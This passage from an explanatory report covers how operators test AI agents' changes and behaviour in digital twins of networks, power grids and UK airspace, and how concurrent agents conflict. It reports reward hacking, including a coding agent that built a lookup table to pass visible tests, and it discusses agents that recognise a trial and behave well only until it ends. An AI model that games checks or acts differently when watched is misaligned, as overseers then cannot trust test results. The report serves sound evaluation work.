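Here the fraction is 0.06/0.47, or about one eighth. At a 5% base rate, the odds of a fault are 1 to 19 before the test and about 1 to 149 after a pass. If half of all proposals were faulty, a pass would leave an 11% chance of a fault. A block multiplies the odds by 0.94/0.53, which is less than two, so Aether's passes are much more informative than its blocks. Blocks would be more informative if the check had fewer false alarms. With the 3% error rates that Xia measured for the ordinary grid gate on untampered data, 63% of blocked changes would be faulty at the same 5% base rate.

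This calculation treats Aether's averages as pooled rates, as if every kind of change had the same chance of a mistake. Calculating false alarms for each scenario and then averaging them makes little difference, giving 56% instead of 53%. Differences in the miss rate between scenarios matter more. Aether missed the faulty router-maintenance change in 40% of runs, so a pass in that scenario lowers a 5% chance of a fault only to about 3%. The 94% also comes from repeated runs on just eight faulty changes, so Aether's detection rate for new faults could be quite different.

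### Retries

An agent usually tries again when its change fails. Suppose a task is too hard for the agent, so every attempt is faulty, and each attempt has an independent 6% chance of passing the checks anyway. The probability that the checks block all of the first ten attempts is 0.94^10, or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance that at least one faulty change gets through.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, always fails at 50 of them and always does the other 950 correctly. With one attempt per task, about 447 sound changes and 3 faulty ones would pass at Aether's error rates. With up to ten attempts, 948 sound changes and 23 faulty ones would pass. The share of faulty changes among those that pass rises from 0.7% to 2.4%. Forbidding retries would prevent this increase but would also block more than half of the sound changes.

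The number of attempts a change takes to pass is evidence of whether it is faulty, and an operator who records only the final result loses that evidence. In this example, a change that passes on the first attempt has a 0.7% chance of being faulty. A change that first passes on the tenth attempt has a 54% chance, because nearly all sound changes have already passed by then.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the copy lists the wrong limit for a power line, an action that overloads the line may pass on the first attempt. If a check reliably detects a certain fault, resubmitting the same change won't help it pass. An agent that reads the failure report and revises its change is more likely to pass each time, but the revision may satisfy the check without correcting the fault.

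### Fitting the change to the checks

The door test in Minecraft succeeds when a particular block receives power. An agent could repair the door, or it could run a redstone wire to that block and leave the door jammed. Either edit would make the test pass. If the agent keeps whatever passes, its change gradually comes to fit the checks, including their gaps, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat.

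*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 30 programming tasks, from a small parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. As they worked, the agents could run a visible set of tests that covered each feature separately. A hidden set combined the same features, as the written specification required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query.

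The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Large gaps between the two results were more common in longer programs. The gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. But length is only a rough guide, since some short programs also had features that were hard to combine.

In one run, OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that only looked up the answers there. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because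 it had the higher visible score.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden results "reward hacking", a broad use of the term. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not by itself prove that a model gamed the tests, since it may have made a mistake. Either way, a gate that used only the visible tests would let the faulty program through.

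The right remedy depends on the cause of the gap. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25 points. More tests help an agent that can do the task but lacks feedback, though they may not help if the task is too hard. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either, and the worst gaps often widened. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The study's models included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

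### Withheld checks and other remedies

An operator can withhold some checks from the agent and run them only on the final version of its change. The agent should not see the result and try again, because even a bare "fail" helps it select a version that passes. If a retry is necessary, the operator can draw new test cases at random. For example, the agent may know that every office must reach the mail server, but not which addresses the next test will use.

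An exhaustive check, such as a verifier that covers every possible packet, leaves no untested cases for the agent to exploit. The agent can still exploit a property that nobody specified or an error in the verifier's model, so withheld checks are most useful for catching those problems.

Withheld tests helped less in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which gave coding agents problems on which cheating was easy and compared ways of detecting it. A language model that read the solutions was very good at recognizing clear cases, and withheld tests added little. But a gate also has to stop honest mistakes, which withheld tests can reveal. Language-model judges can also miss cheating. Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark with 54 categories of exploit, on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63%.

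Limiting the number of attempts is simpler. With three attempts instead of ten, the chance of a false pass on a task that is too hard falls from 46% to 17%. After the third failure, a person can examine the task and decide whether the agent or the check is at fault.

The operator can also require the change to pass on a second copy built in a different way, such as an emulation alongside a model. If each copy independently misses 6% of faulty changes, both miss 0.36%, and the chance that at least one of ten faulty attempts passes both is 3.5%. But at Aether's rate of false alarms, the two copies together would block 78% of sound changes.

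Assuming independence is also too optimistic. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. In their view, a second version still helps, but less than multiplying the failure probabilities would suggest.

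Testing may not reveal how often different versions of a program fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three versions vote on each answer. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would estimate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

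## Testing the agent, and testing the copy against reality

An AI air traffic controller is harder to test than a fixed change because each of its instructions depends on where the aircraft are, which depends partly on its earlier instructions. If an agent picks one of ten instructions every minute, there are 10^30 possible sequences in half an hour. A trial can cover only a few of them, so testers have to use the results to predict how the agent will act in situations it has not met.

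The copy's task is also harder than in the Minecraft example, where it only had to match the world before and after one edit. A copy for testing an agent must respond realistically to whatever the agent does, including things no human controller has tried. Project Bluebird, which built the copy of UK airspace, has worked on both problems.

### How the airspace twin works

The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*). The records contain radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, controllers' instructions and weather. They also contain the agreements between controllers about where and at what height an aircraft will pass from one sector to the next. A sector is a block of airspace, and one controller normally directs all the aircraft in it.

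In replay mode, the twin moves every aircraft along its recorded track. Researchers can choose one or more sectors to simulate. When an aircraft comes under the control of a simulated sector, the twin stops following the record and calculates the flight from the agent's instructions. The aircraft remains simulated until it leaves the airspace, while traffic elsewhere continues along its recorded tracks. The agent therefore receives aircraft at the times and heights at which they really arrived.

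Replayed traffic, like the recorded route announcements at the edge of a copied computer network, can't respond to what the agent does. If the agent hands over an aircraft at an unexpected height, the recorded aircraft in the next sector won't move out of its way. To avoid this, people can control the neighbouring sectors. Karp and Iannotta, two journalists who interviewed the researchers, describe a trial with historic traffic in which an agent controlled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London and human controllers directed the sector above it. Controllers have also corrected the copy, for example by pointing out that a sector had the wrong shape.

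Human neighbours may treat an agent differently from a colleague. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms. The controllers used shortcuts and unspoken agreements with experienced colleagues they knew well, but worked more cautiously and made their intentions explicit with newcomers. Recordings of controllers working with human colleagues can't show which style they would adopt with an agent.

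The twin also has to predict flights that never took place. The industry's standard model, the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), calculates a single climb or descent for each type of aircraft from its thrust, drag and energy. Real flights of the same type differ, partly because nobody on the ground knows the aircraft's exact mass or the pilot's settings. The twin therefore adds a correction learned from past flights. For a descending aircraft, the drag at height *h* is

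*D*(*h*) = *μ*(*h*) + *α*₁*φ*₁(*h*) + *α*₂*φ*₂(*h*) + …

Here *μ* is the average drag at that height, and each *φ* is a typical way past flights differed from that average. The weights *α* set how much of each difference to add. The twin draws random weights for each new aircraft, does the same for its airspeed, and solves BADA's energy equation. Fifty draws produce fifty different descents, and the equation keeps them physically plausible.

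The simulation includes other uncertainties too. The agent sees a wind forecast but not the wind that moves the simulated aircraft. A simulated pilot follows instructions after a delay, and researchers can make the pilot misunderstand the instructions. Pepper and colleagues warn that an agent trained without such variation may learn the exact tracks in the simulation and cope badly with real traffic.

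The twin runs the whole airspace at about 10 times real speed, a single sector at about 50 times, and the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times. The rule of three requires 30,000 exercises for a claim of at most one failure in 10,000. At 50 times real speed, one copy could run that many half-hour exercises in 12.5 days. But the agent would also have to make decisions 50 times faster, and a program would have to judge the results because no person could follow them.

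### The trainee controllers' exam

New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapted the course for AI agents. The agents could run the practice exercises any number of times, but the researchers withheld the exam exercises.

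Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules, which its developers based on interviews with experts and on training materials. Falcon searches for a set of flight paths that is efficient and keeps the aircraft apart. Neither agent is a language model. Each agent controlled the aircraft in three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor then used the reports to grade four skills. The exam did not test radio communication or human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

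| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill, so all three attempts failed. NATS researcher Richard Cannon gives one reason in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade association for air traffic services. The researchers had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could respond in real time, and it then sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon blames a lack of processing power rather than the agent's logic.

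That may be right for that agent, but it is a less convincing explanation for Hawk, which doesn't plan beyond its next instruction and twice failed on safety. Speed is also part of a controller's job. If researchers paused the copy whenever an agent needed more time, a pass would not show that the agent could control live traffic.

Controllers must keep any two aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The assessors found that neither Falcon nor Hawk ever broke this rule. This makes the safety grades surprising at first, but the course also requires controllers to *ensure* separation, which means that the aircraft must stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions.

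Suppose an aircraft needs to climb through the height of another that is crossing its path. If the controller clears it to climb all the way, the two may miss each other comfortably, but only if the wind and the rate of climb are as expected. To ensure separation, the controller would first clear it to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and allow the rest of the climb later. In their comments on Hawk, the assessors listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

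A count of collisions or lost separations would have missed these faults. Three exercises last 90 minutes in total, and by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent that completes them without a failure has only an even chance of completing another 90 minutes without one. The assessors learned more from the same 90 minutes because they judged the agent's method, and risky methods occur much more often than accidents.

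Such judgements are useful only if different instructors reach similar ones. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 half-hour runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), far above what chance would produce. They were as consistent about agents as about trainees. They could still disagree about a single run, which is a good reason to have a second person moderate the grades.

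Hawk's better result in August is harder to interpret. In January, it failed three times to get aircraft to the agreed height before they left its sector, and this never happened in August. Its developers had used the assessors' comments to make it detect conflicts earlier and get aircraft to their exit heights more reliably. But both tests appear to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises. Keane and colleagues count 12 versions of the exam, so Hawk could be retested on new ones.

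Controllers remained critical of both agents in later sessions, described in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers showed them which aircraft had influenced each decision and, for Falcon, the planned flight paths as well. The controllers often judged the agents' work to be below professional standards. Hawk, for example, treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. At that speed, the second aircraft gains one nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers considered the risk negligible.

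These displays help observers predict what an agent will do. An unnecessary precaution does no harm in a quiet exercise, but an observer who can see the rule behind it can work out that the same rule might cause congestion in a busy sector. The controllers found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon, whose plans involve many aircraft at once, so the displays may help least with the more complex agents, whose actions are hardest to predict.

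Nobody has yet decided what such an agent would do in live operations. Procter and Rouncefield describe two possibilities. Either an agent controls the sector and a human supervises it, or a human controls the sector and the agent makes recommendations. A trial of the agent alone tests neither arrangement. If the agent controls the sector, safety depends partly on whether the supervisor notices a bad instruction in time, and supervisors who rarely control traffic themselves may lose the skill this requires. UK controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep their qualification.

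### Shadow trials

In a shadow trial, an agent receives live data and gives instructions, but only the aircraft in the copy follow them. Human controllers continue to direct the real ones. Karp and Iannotta describe the project's plan for such a trial in 2026. Flight data would travel only one way, from the operations building to the researchers' servers, so the agent's instructions could not reach real aircraft. The researchers would then compare the agent's performance with that of the human controllers.

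In January 2026, Keane and colleagues reported that the project had gained access to live data, but they still described the shadow trial as an aim. The project's two papers from November cover simulated exercises and observations of controllers at work, and neither reports a shadow trial.

Live traffic would test things that a replay can't. The developers can't have fitted the agent to it, because it hasn't happened yet. The data may arrive late or in a different format. The twin must also use weather forecasts, whereas for past flights it can use wind data reconstructed afterwards.

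However, the copy and the live world diverge as soon as the agent acts differently from the human controller. Suppose the controller leaves an aircraft on its course, and the agent turns the aircraft's digital counterpart by 10 degrees. At 450 knots, each covers 30 nautical miles in four minutes, which puts them about 5.2 nautical miles apart. This is more than the required separation, so another aircraft could be in conflict with one but not the other.

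The researchers could reset the copy to match the live traffic after every instruction. The agent would then always face a real situation, but human controllers would have created it, so the agent would never have to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. The researchers could instead let the copy run on, as the twin does with aircraft in a simulated sector. The agent would then face those consequences, but the twin's model of flight would compute them.

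Neither method shows how people would respond to the agent. A pilot may query an odd instruction or ask for a different altitude because of turbulence. The controller of the next sector may refuse a handover. In a shadow trial, nobody receives the agent's instructions to object to. Researchers can learn about these reactions only from people who deal with the agent, first in simulations with human pilots and controllers and eventually in live use, which an operator would normally start on a small scale.

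A shadow trial is better suited to testing the copy. If the researchers enter the human controllers' instructions instead of the agent's, the digital aircraft should move as the real ones do, and any difference comes from an error in the data or the model.

### Comparing the airspace copy with reality

For the exam, the twin had to match NATS's training simulator rather than real air traffic. Researchers ran the twin with the instructions that trainees had given in past exercises and compared its aircraft positions with the simulator's. Instructors suggested allowing differences of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the required separation, because smaller errors were unlikely to create or remove a conflict.

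In all 31 practice exercises, the average errors were well below these limits. In the three exam exercises, 92% to 100% of the aircraft stayed within them, and the researchers checked the others by hand. This is good evidence that the agents faced the same traffic problems as the trainees. But the comparison is between two simulations, so it provides no evidence about real aircraft.

For those, Pepper and colleagues used a week of recorded traffic from July 2019. They compared the twin's most likely prediction with BADA's for descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in this airspace. The table gives the average errors.

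| Quantity | Twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute |

The twin is clearly better, but its errors are not small. If an aircraft kept descending 566 feet per minute faster than predicted, it would be 1,000 feet from its predicted height in under two minutes. This is one reason the twin generates a range of possible descents and controllers have to ensure separation. The week also falls within the three months the developers used for the model's training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about present-day traffic.

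Keane and colleagues organize such results in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim to its evidence and states the assumptions at each step. Engineers have used assurance cases for safety-critical systems for decades. The main claim here is that the twin has enough accuracy and fidelity to train and test agents.

The researchers compare the cleaned data with the real world, the replay with the cleaned data, and the predicted flights with the replay. The last part of the argument covers the twin's connection to the agents, including whether messages arrive complete and within a radar cycle of about six seconds. Checking one stage at a time helps the researchers locate errors. For example, the records sometimes list an instruction to descend "when ready" as an instruction to descend immediately, so the simulated aircraft descends too early even if the flight model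 is perfect. The researchers use the radar data to find when the pilot really began the descent and correct the record.

The case tests accuracy and fidelity separately. To test fidelity, which here includes whether simulated flights vary as much as real ones, the researchers compare whole groups of flights. For example, they compare how long Boeing 737-800s take to descend in the copy and in reality. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.158, so at some point the share of aircraft that have finished descending differs by about 16 percentage points. Another measure of the difference between the distributions is about 32 seconds.

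To test accuracy, the researchers plan to check predictions for individual flights. Ranges the twin gives with 95% confidence should contain the true value for 95% of real flights. The twin could pass one test and fail the other. It might produce the right mixture of fast and slow descents but predict a fast one for an aircraft that descends slowly. Or it might predict the average descent every time, with modest errors, and leave out the unusually slow descents that cause conflicts.

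The fidelity measures have no pass mark yet, so a result of 0.158 can't fail. Keane and colleagues start by checking whether the distributions look similar and whether each new version of the model improves on the last. They do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use, and they present the case as an outline of the evidence they still need. The case also doesn't cover safety. For operational use, they would need stricter limits and would have to examine the worst errors as well as the average ones.

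They also assume that they can assure the twin and the agents separately, though they acknowledge that the two may interact in unexpected ways. This could happen with an optimizing agent like Falcon. If the twin slightly overestimates how fast aircraft climb, Falcon's search will favour plans that rely on fast climbs, because these look most efficient. An error that is harmless on average could then affect many of Falcon's decisions.

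With a live feed, the twin would also need to detect late data and traffic unlike anything in its records, and warn the agent when its predictions are no longer reliable. Even then, the researchers can score a prediction only after the aircraft has flown. The Alan Turing Institute is leading an 11-month project, DARTER, on continuous assurance for twins in air traffic control and other safety-critical settings, according to Digital Catapult's *UK Digital Twin Centre to accelerate digital twin innovation*.

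Rules for automated vehicles are more developed. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers who rely on simulation to show that the simulator is credible. They must address its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose, and validate it against real data. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle rules, lists the same five properties in its guidelines for validating automated driving.

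Pepper and colleagues found only high-level principles from regulators and no detailed published standards for digital twins or machine-learned models in air traffic control. The Bluebird researchers therefore have to propose their own measures and limits, which a regulator may later reject.

### Agents that recognize a test

Even a perfect copy can give a misleading result if the agent acts differently in it. Hawk and Falcon have no concept of a test, so they could do this only because of differences in the data they receive. But language models can recognize signs of a test. For instance, an agent that had read about NATS's training could know that Medway is a fictional sector. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in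 an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

That figure doesn't come from a copy of an airspace or a power grid, and a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. If it does, the trial's result can be wrong in either direction. An agent may be more careful because it expects someone to check its work, and the trial then produces a false pass. It may also take risks because it believes no real aircraft are involved, which can cause a false alarm.

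A pass can be much weaker evidence of safety when harmful agents recognize the trial. Suppose 5% of candidate agents are harmful, and a trial passes every sound agent and catches 94% of the harmful ones that don't recognize it. If none recognize it, an agent that passes has a 0.3% chance of being harmful. If nine in ten harmful agents recognize the trial and behave well until it is over, about 91% of harmful agents pass, and an agent that passes has a 4.6% chance of being harmful. Repeating the trial barely helps if the same agents recognize it every time.

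A fixed change doesn't have this problem. If Claude suspected a test while planning the Mars routes, that may have affected the commands it wrote, but the engineers checked those same commands before sending them. The exception is a change that contains a program, because a program can check the machine's name or the date and run differently on the live system. Operators should treat such a change more like an agent and examine its code as well as its effects.

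Researchers can make a trial harder to recognize by using real sectors and live traffic, as a shadow trial does. Alternatively, they can test each instruction before sending it. The airspace twin may be fast enough to do this for a single sector. At 50 times real speed, a copy can simulate the next five minutes in the six seconds between radar updates, and several copies in parallel could try different winds and pilot delays.

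But blocking an instruction is riskier in the air than on a power grid. The gate in TwinGridShield can leave the grid as it is, while aircraft keep moving and may need an instruction within a minute. If every instruction meets the exam's safety standard, keeping the aircraft apart even when no other follows, the gate can block the next one and leave a human controller time to take over.

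## Changes made by others after the copy was taken

A trial's result applies to the snapshot it started from. Aether took almost seven minutes to replay each Swisscom outage, and in that time another engineer can reconfigure a router or a cable can fail. Waiting for a person to approve the change may add hours. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that some agents work on one task for hours or days. The usual methods for coordinating simultaneous changes come from databases, where a transaction (a group of reads and writes that the database treats as a unit) typically lasts milliseconds.

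### Overwrites, outdated facts and write skew

The simplest conflict is an overwrite, in which two agents edit the same object and the later edit erases the earlier one. In a small experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time, and edits disappeared without warning in all 20 trials. Pasting the Minecraft bridge would also overwrite part of the wall of the boathouse on the riverbank. Overwrites are easy to detect because the same object appears in both lists of differences. OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, rejects an edit if someone else has changed the object since the editor downloaded it.

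A change can also rely on a fact that is no longer true. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads the date of a trip, 14 June, from a shared record and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile the traveller moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the flight for 14 June. The two edits don't overlap, because one alters the trip record and the other creates a booking. Repeating the checks may not catch the error either. A flight on 14 June is a valid booking, so it fails only if a check compares it with the trip date.

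In Khan's experiments, agents acted on outdated information in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the task. Khan designed the 1% and 100% tasks to produce those results, so the figures don't measure how common the problem is in practice.

The hardest conflict to notice involves two changes that are safe alone and harmful together. Suppose two links join a company's north and south sites. One agent wants to take down link 1 for repairs, and another wants to take down link 2 for an upgrade. If 1 stands for a working link and 0 for a link that is down, the sites stay connected as long as the two values add up to at least 1. Each agent tests its change on its own copy of the same snapshot:

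| State | Link 1 | Link 2 | Sum | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 1 | 1 | 2 | pass |
| First agent's copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | pass |
| Second agent's copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | pass |
| Live network after both changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | fail |

Both copies were accurate and both checks were correct, so both checks would still have passed with a more detailed copy or an exhaustive verifier. Database researchers call this problem write skew. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) defines it as a broken constraint that no transaction could have broken alone, and credits Berenson and colleagues with identifying the problem.

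A textual comparison misses write skew. The settings for link 1 and link 2 may be in different routers' configuration files. A version-control program such as Git looks for edits to the same or neighbouring lines, finds none, and merges both changes. Neither file contains the rule that at least one link must work.

If the agents had worked one after the other, the second would have started with one link already down, and its check would have failed. Databases can guarantee *serializability*, which means that simultaneous transactions have the same outcome as running them one at a time in some order. Running the two agents in either order would not leave both links down, so serializability rules out that outcome.

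Lyu and colleagues recorded a similar failure on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together to run many programs. A faulty release had left three programs on a bad version, and one agent had to find and repair them. Another agent had to create a "canary" of one of these programs, a trial installation that would later receive a small share of live traffic. The canary had to use whatever version that program was running. The repair agent listed the faulty programs before the canary existed. The other agent read the version number at 4.5 seconds and created the canary, with the bad version, at 6.1 seconds. The repair agent corrected the three programs on its list at 8.2 seconds.

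Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad version, and no alarm would have sounded until the canary received traffic. If the agents had run one at a time, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the good version. On ten sets of tasks in which agents competed for the same resources, uncoordinated agents reached a correct result in 13% of trials.

### Comparing versions before applying a change

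To detect an outdated pass, the gate needs a record of everything the trial read, with a version number for each item. In the two-link example, the second agent edits only link 2, but its check reads the state of both, so the record might list link 1 at version 7 and link 2 at version 4. Just before applying the change, the gate compares these numbers with the current ones in the live network. The first agent's change has raised link 1 to version 8, so the gate refuses the second agent's change.

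The gate must compare the versions and apply the change as a single step. Otherwise, two gates could both compare versions while both links are working, and then each take down a different link.

The record must also include what the trial looked for and didn't find. The repair agent on the Kubernetes cluster read a list that did not contain the canary. If the list as a whole had a version number, creating the canary would have changed it, which would have shown that the agent needed to read the list again.

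When the versions differ, the operator can rebase the change, which means applying the same edits to a fresh copy and repeating the checks. In the two-link example, the repeated check fails, and the upgrade has to wait until link 1 works again. If the agent based its decision on the outdated fact, as with the flight, rebasing isn't enough, and the agent has to reconsider the change. The record should therefore cover what the agent read as well as what the checks read.

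Repeating every check is wasteful if only a small part of the network has changed. *Aether* describes a digital twin that divides its data into layers, such as interfaces, routing and filters, and computes a digest for each device and layer. A digest is a short code calculated from the data, and in practice it changes whenever the data do. After a conflict, the system repeats only the checks for layers whose digests have changed and for layers that depend on them, since a new filter, for example, can affect routing.

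The paper illustrates this with three changes. One alters layers A and B, passes and goes live. Another alters only layer C, which is independent of the other layers, so it can go live without a rebase. The third also alters layer B and fails at first. It passes after a correction, but by then the live network contains a different change to layer B, so the corrected version needs a rebase.

This method needs a complete list of dependencies between layers. If links 1 and 2 belong to different routers, the two changes alter different digests. The system would detect the conflict only if its list showed that the routes between the sites depend on the interfaces of both routers. Aether's developers tested one change at a time, so its 94% detection rate provides no evidence about such conflicts.

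Two other systems from 2026 compare versions at every step of an agent's work. To save time, they predict the agent's next commands and run them early on copies while the agent is still thinking or waiting for a slow test. When the agent issues one of these commands, the system must check whether the early result is still valid.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) records every file that a command reads or looks for without finding. It accepts an early result only if the agent issued exactly that command, none of these files has changed, the recorded output is intact, and the command's own edits can still be applied. Otherwise it discards the copy and runs the command again. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It gives the whole file system one version number and accepts an early result only if the command and this number both match. This avoids tracking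 which files a command reads, but any edit to any file invalidates all outstanding results.

Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 of TomasuLLM's decisions and found no wrongly accepted results. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of about 0.075% on the rate of such mistakes. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a renamed folder or a file that appeared after a failed search, and the system caught all 20. This is good evidence that comparing versions works when the record is complete. However, the results became outdated through one agent's own edits in a private workspace, and the experiments did not include other users. AOSpec's experiments replayed recorded sessions to measure the time saved and included no comparable audit.

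In a busy shared world, AOSpec's rule would reject most results. Suppose other people's changes reach a network at random, 12 an hour on average, and a trial takes seven minutes. An average of 1.4 changes arrive during the trial, and the chance that none does is e^(−1.4), or about 25%. The gate would reject about three quarters of passing results as outdated. If only one change in 20 affects anything the trial read, a gate that checks only those items would reject about 7%. But this narrower check is safe only if the record of what the trial read is complete. Agents also tend to read far more than they need, and Lyu and colleagues mention searches through entire code repositories, so a complete record can cause many needless rejections.

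### The cost of locks and retries

An operator can prevent conflicts by locking everything an agent reads until it has finished. This works well for transactions that last milliseconds, but an agent may hold its locks for minutes or hours. Two agents can also each wait for something the other has locked. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, this happened 0.81 times per trial, and agents working in parallel with locks finished only 4% faster than agents working one at a time. Discarding an agent's work after a conflict and restarting was slower than working one at a time, and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge.

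Khan found much lower overhead from comparing versions, detecting extra token use in only one of three kinds of task, where it was about 8%. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing versions adds little overhead when conflicts are rare, but Lyu and colleagues chose tasks with frequent conflicts, which forced almost one restart per trial. This probably explains why the two studies differ.

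Lyu and colleagues propose another method, CoAgent, which relies on the agents' judgement. It fixes an order for the agents at the start and lets them all act on the live system immediately. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and, if so, repairs only the affected part of its work. Agents using CoAgent were 1.4 times as fast as agents working one at a time, and their share of correct results stayed within 5% of the share for one-at-a-time work. In 5% of trials, an inexpensive model misjudged whether a notification was relevant.

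The method is less suitable as a safeguard because the live system can be in a harmful state until an agent repairs it. On the two-link network, both links could be down until the second agent read its notification and restored one of them.

### Testing changes in a queue

An operator can also put the changes in a queue and test each one on a copy that already contains the accepted ones. In the two-link example, the first agent's change passes. The second agent's copy then starts with link 1 down, so the second change fails its check before anything happens to the live network.

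Testing 40 pending changes in a queue takes 40 tests, while testing every pair takes 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780. At seven minutes per test, run one at a time, the queue would take 4 hours and 40 minutes and the pairs 91 hours. Testing pairs also misses conflicts that arise only among three or more changes. If three links joined the sites, for example, any two could go down safely, but not all three. A queue doesn't need to test the 9,880 possible groups of three separately, because each test includes all the changes accepted so far.

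The pairs could all run at the same time on separate copies, whereas a simple queue has to wait for each result before starting the next test. To save time, the operator can assume that every change will pass and start all 40 tests together, each on a copy that already contains the changes ahead of it in the queue. If only the tenth change fails, the 30 behind it need another test without it. That makes 70 tests, but with enough copies they take only 14 minutes.

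False alarms quickly remove this advantage. Aether blocked about 53% of good changes in its developers' experiments. At that rate, each round of tests would settle only about two changes before a failure invalidated the rest, so the 40 changes would need about 20 rounds.

The order of the queue also determines which agent has to wait. The connectivity check can't show whether the repair or the upgrade is more urgent, so someone has to set priorities.

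A queue covers only the changes that go through it. Link 2 might fail after the first agent's change has passed, or an engineer might log in and change a router directly. So the gate still has to compare versions, or measure the state of the links, just before it applies each change.

### Copy-on-write and branching databases

Rebasing a change requires a fresh copy, and testing a whole queue at once requires one copy per change. Copy-on-write makes this practical. A full copy of a 100-gigabyte database with 8-kilobyte blocks duplicates about 12 million blocks, while a copy-on-write branch duplicates only those that the agent edits.

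An agent that edits rows in 50 blocks therefore adds 400 kilobytes, plus a small amount for the pointers. A thousand such branches add about 400 megabytes, while a thousand full copies would take 100 terabytes.

Copy-on-write also saves time, as Wang and Zheng found for file systems. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a copy-on-write tool that saved the state of a file system in 66 milliseconds, regardless of its size, while saving 2 gigabytes with ordinary containers took 11.21 seconds. Running programs take longer to copy because their memory must be saved too, and the same tool needed 1.46 seconds for 1 gigabyte of memory and files.

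Agents appear to need many more copies than people do. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* cites figures from Neon showing that agents create 20 times as many branches and perform 50 times as many rollbacks. It gives these figures in one sentence, without absolute numbers, so they are better evidence of a large difference than of its exact size.

*BranchBench* measured how well current databases handle such use. Its five workloads imitate agents that repeatedly create a branch, edit it, run queries to evaluate the result, then keep or delete it. No database completed all five within the two-hour limit. The table shows the steps completed by the two most capable systems, Neon and Dolt.

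| Workload | Total steps | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a failure | 10 | all | all |
| Software development | 100 | 25 | all |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | all |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | unknown |

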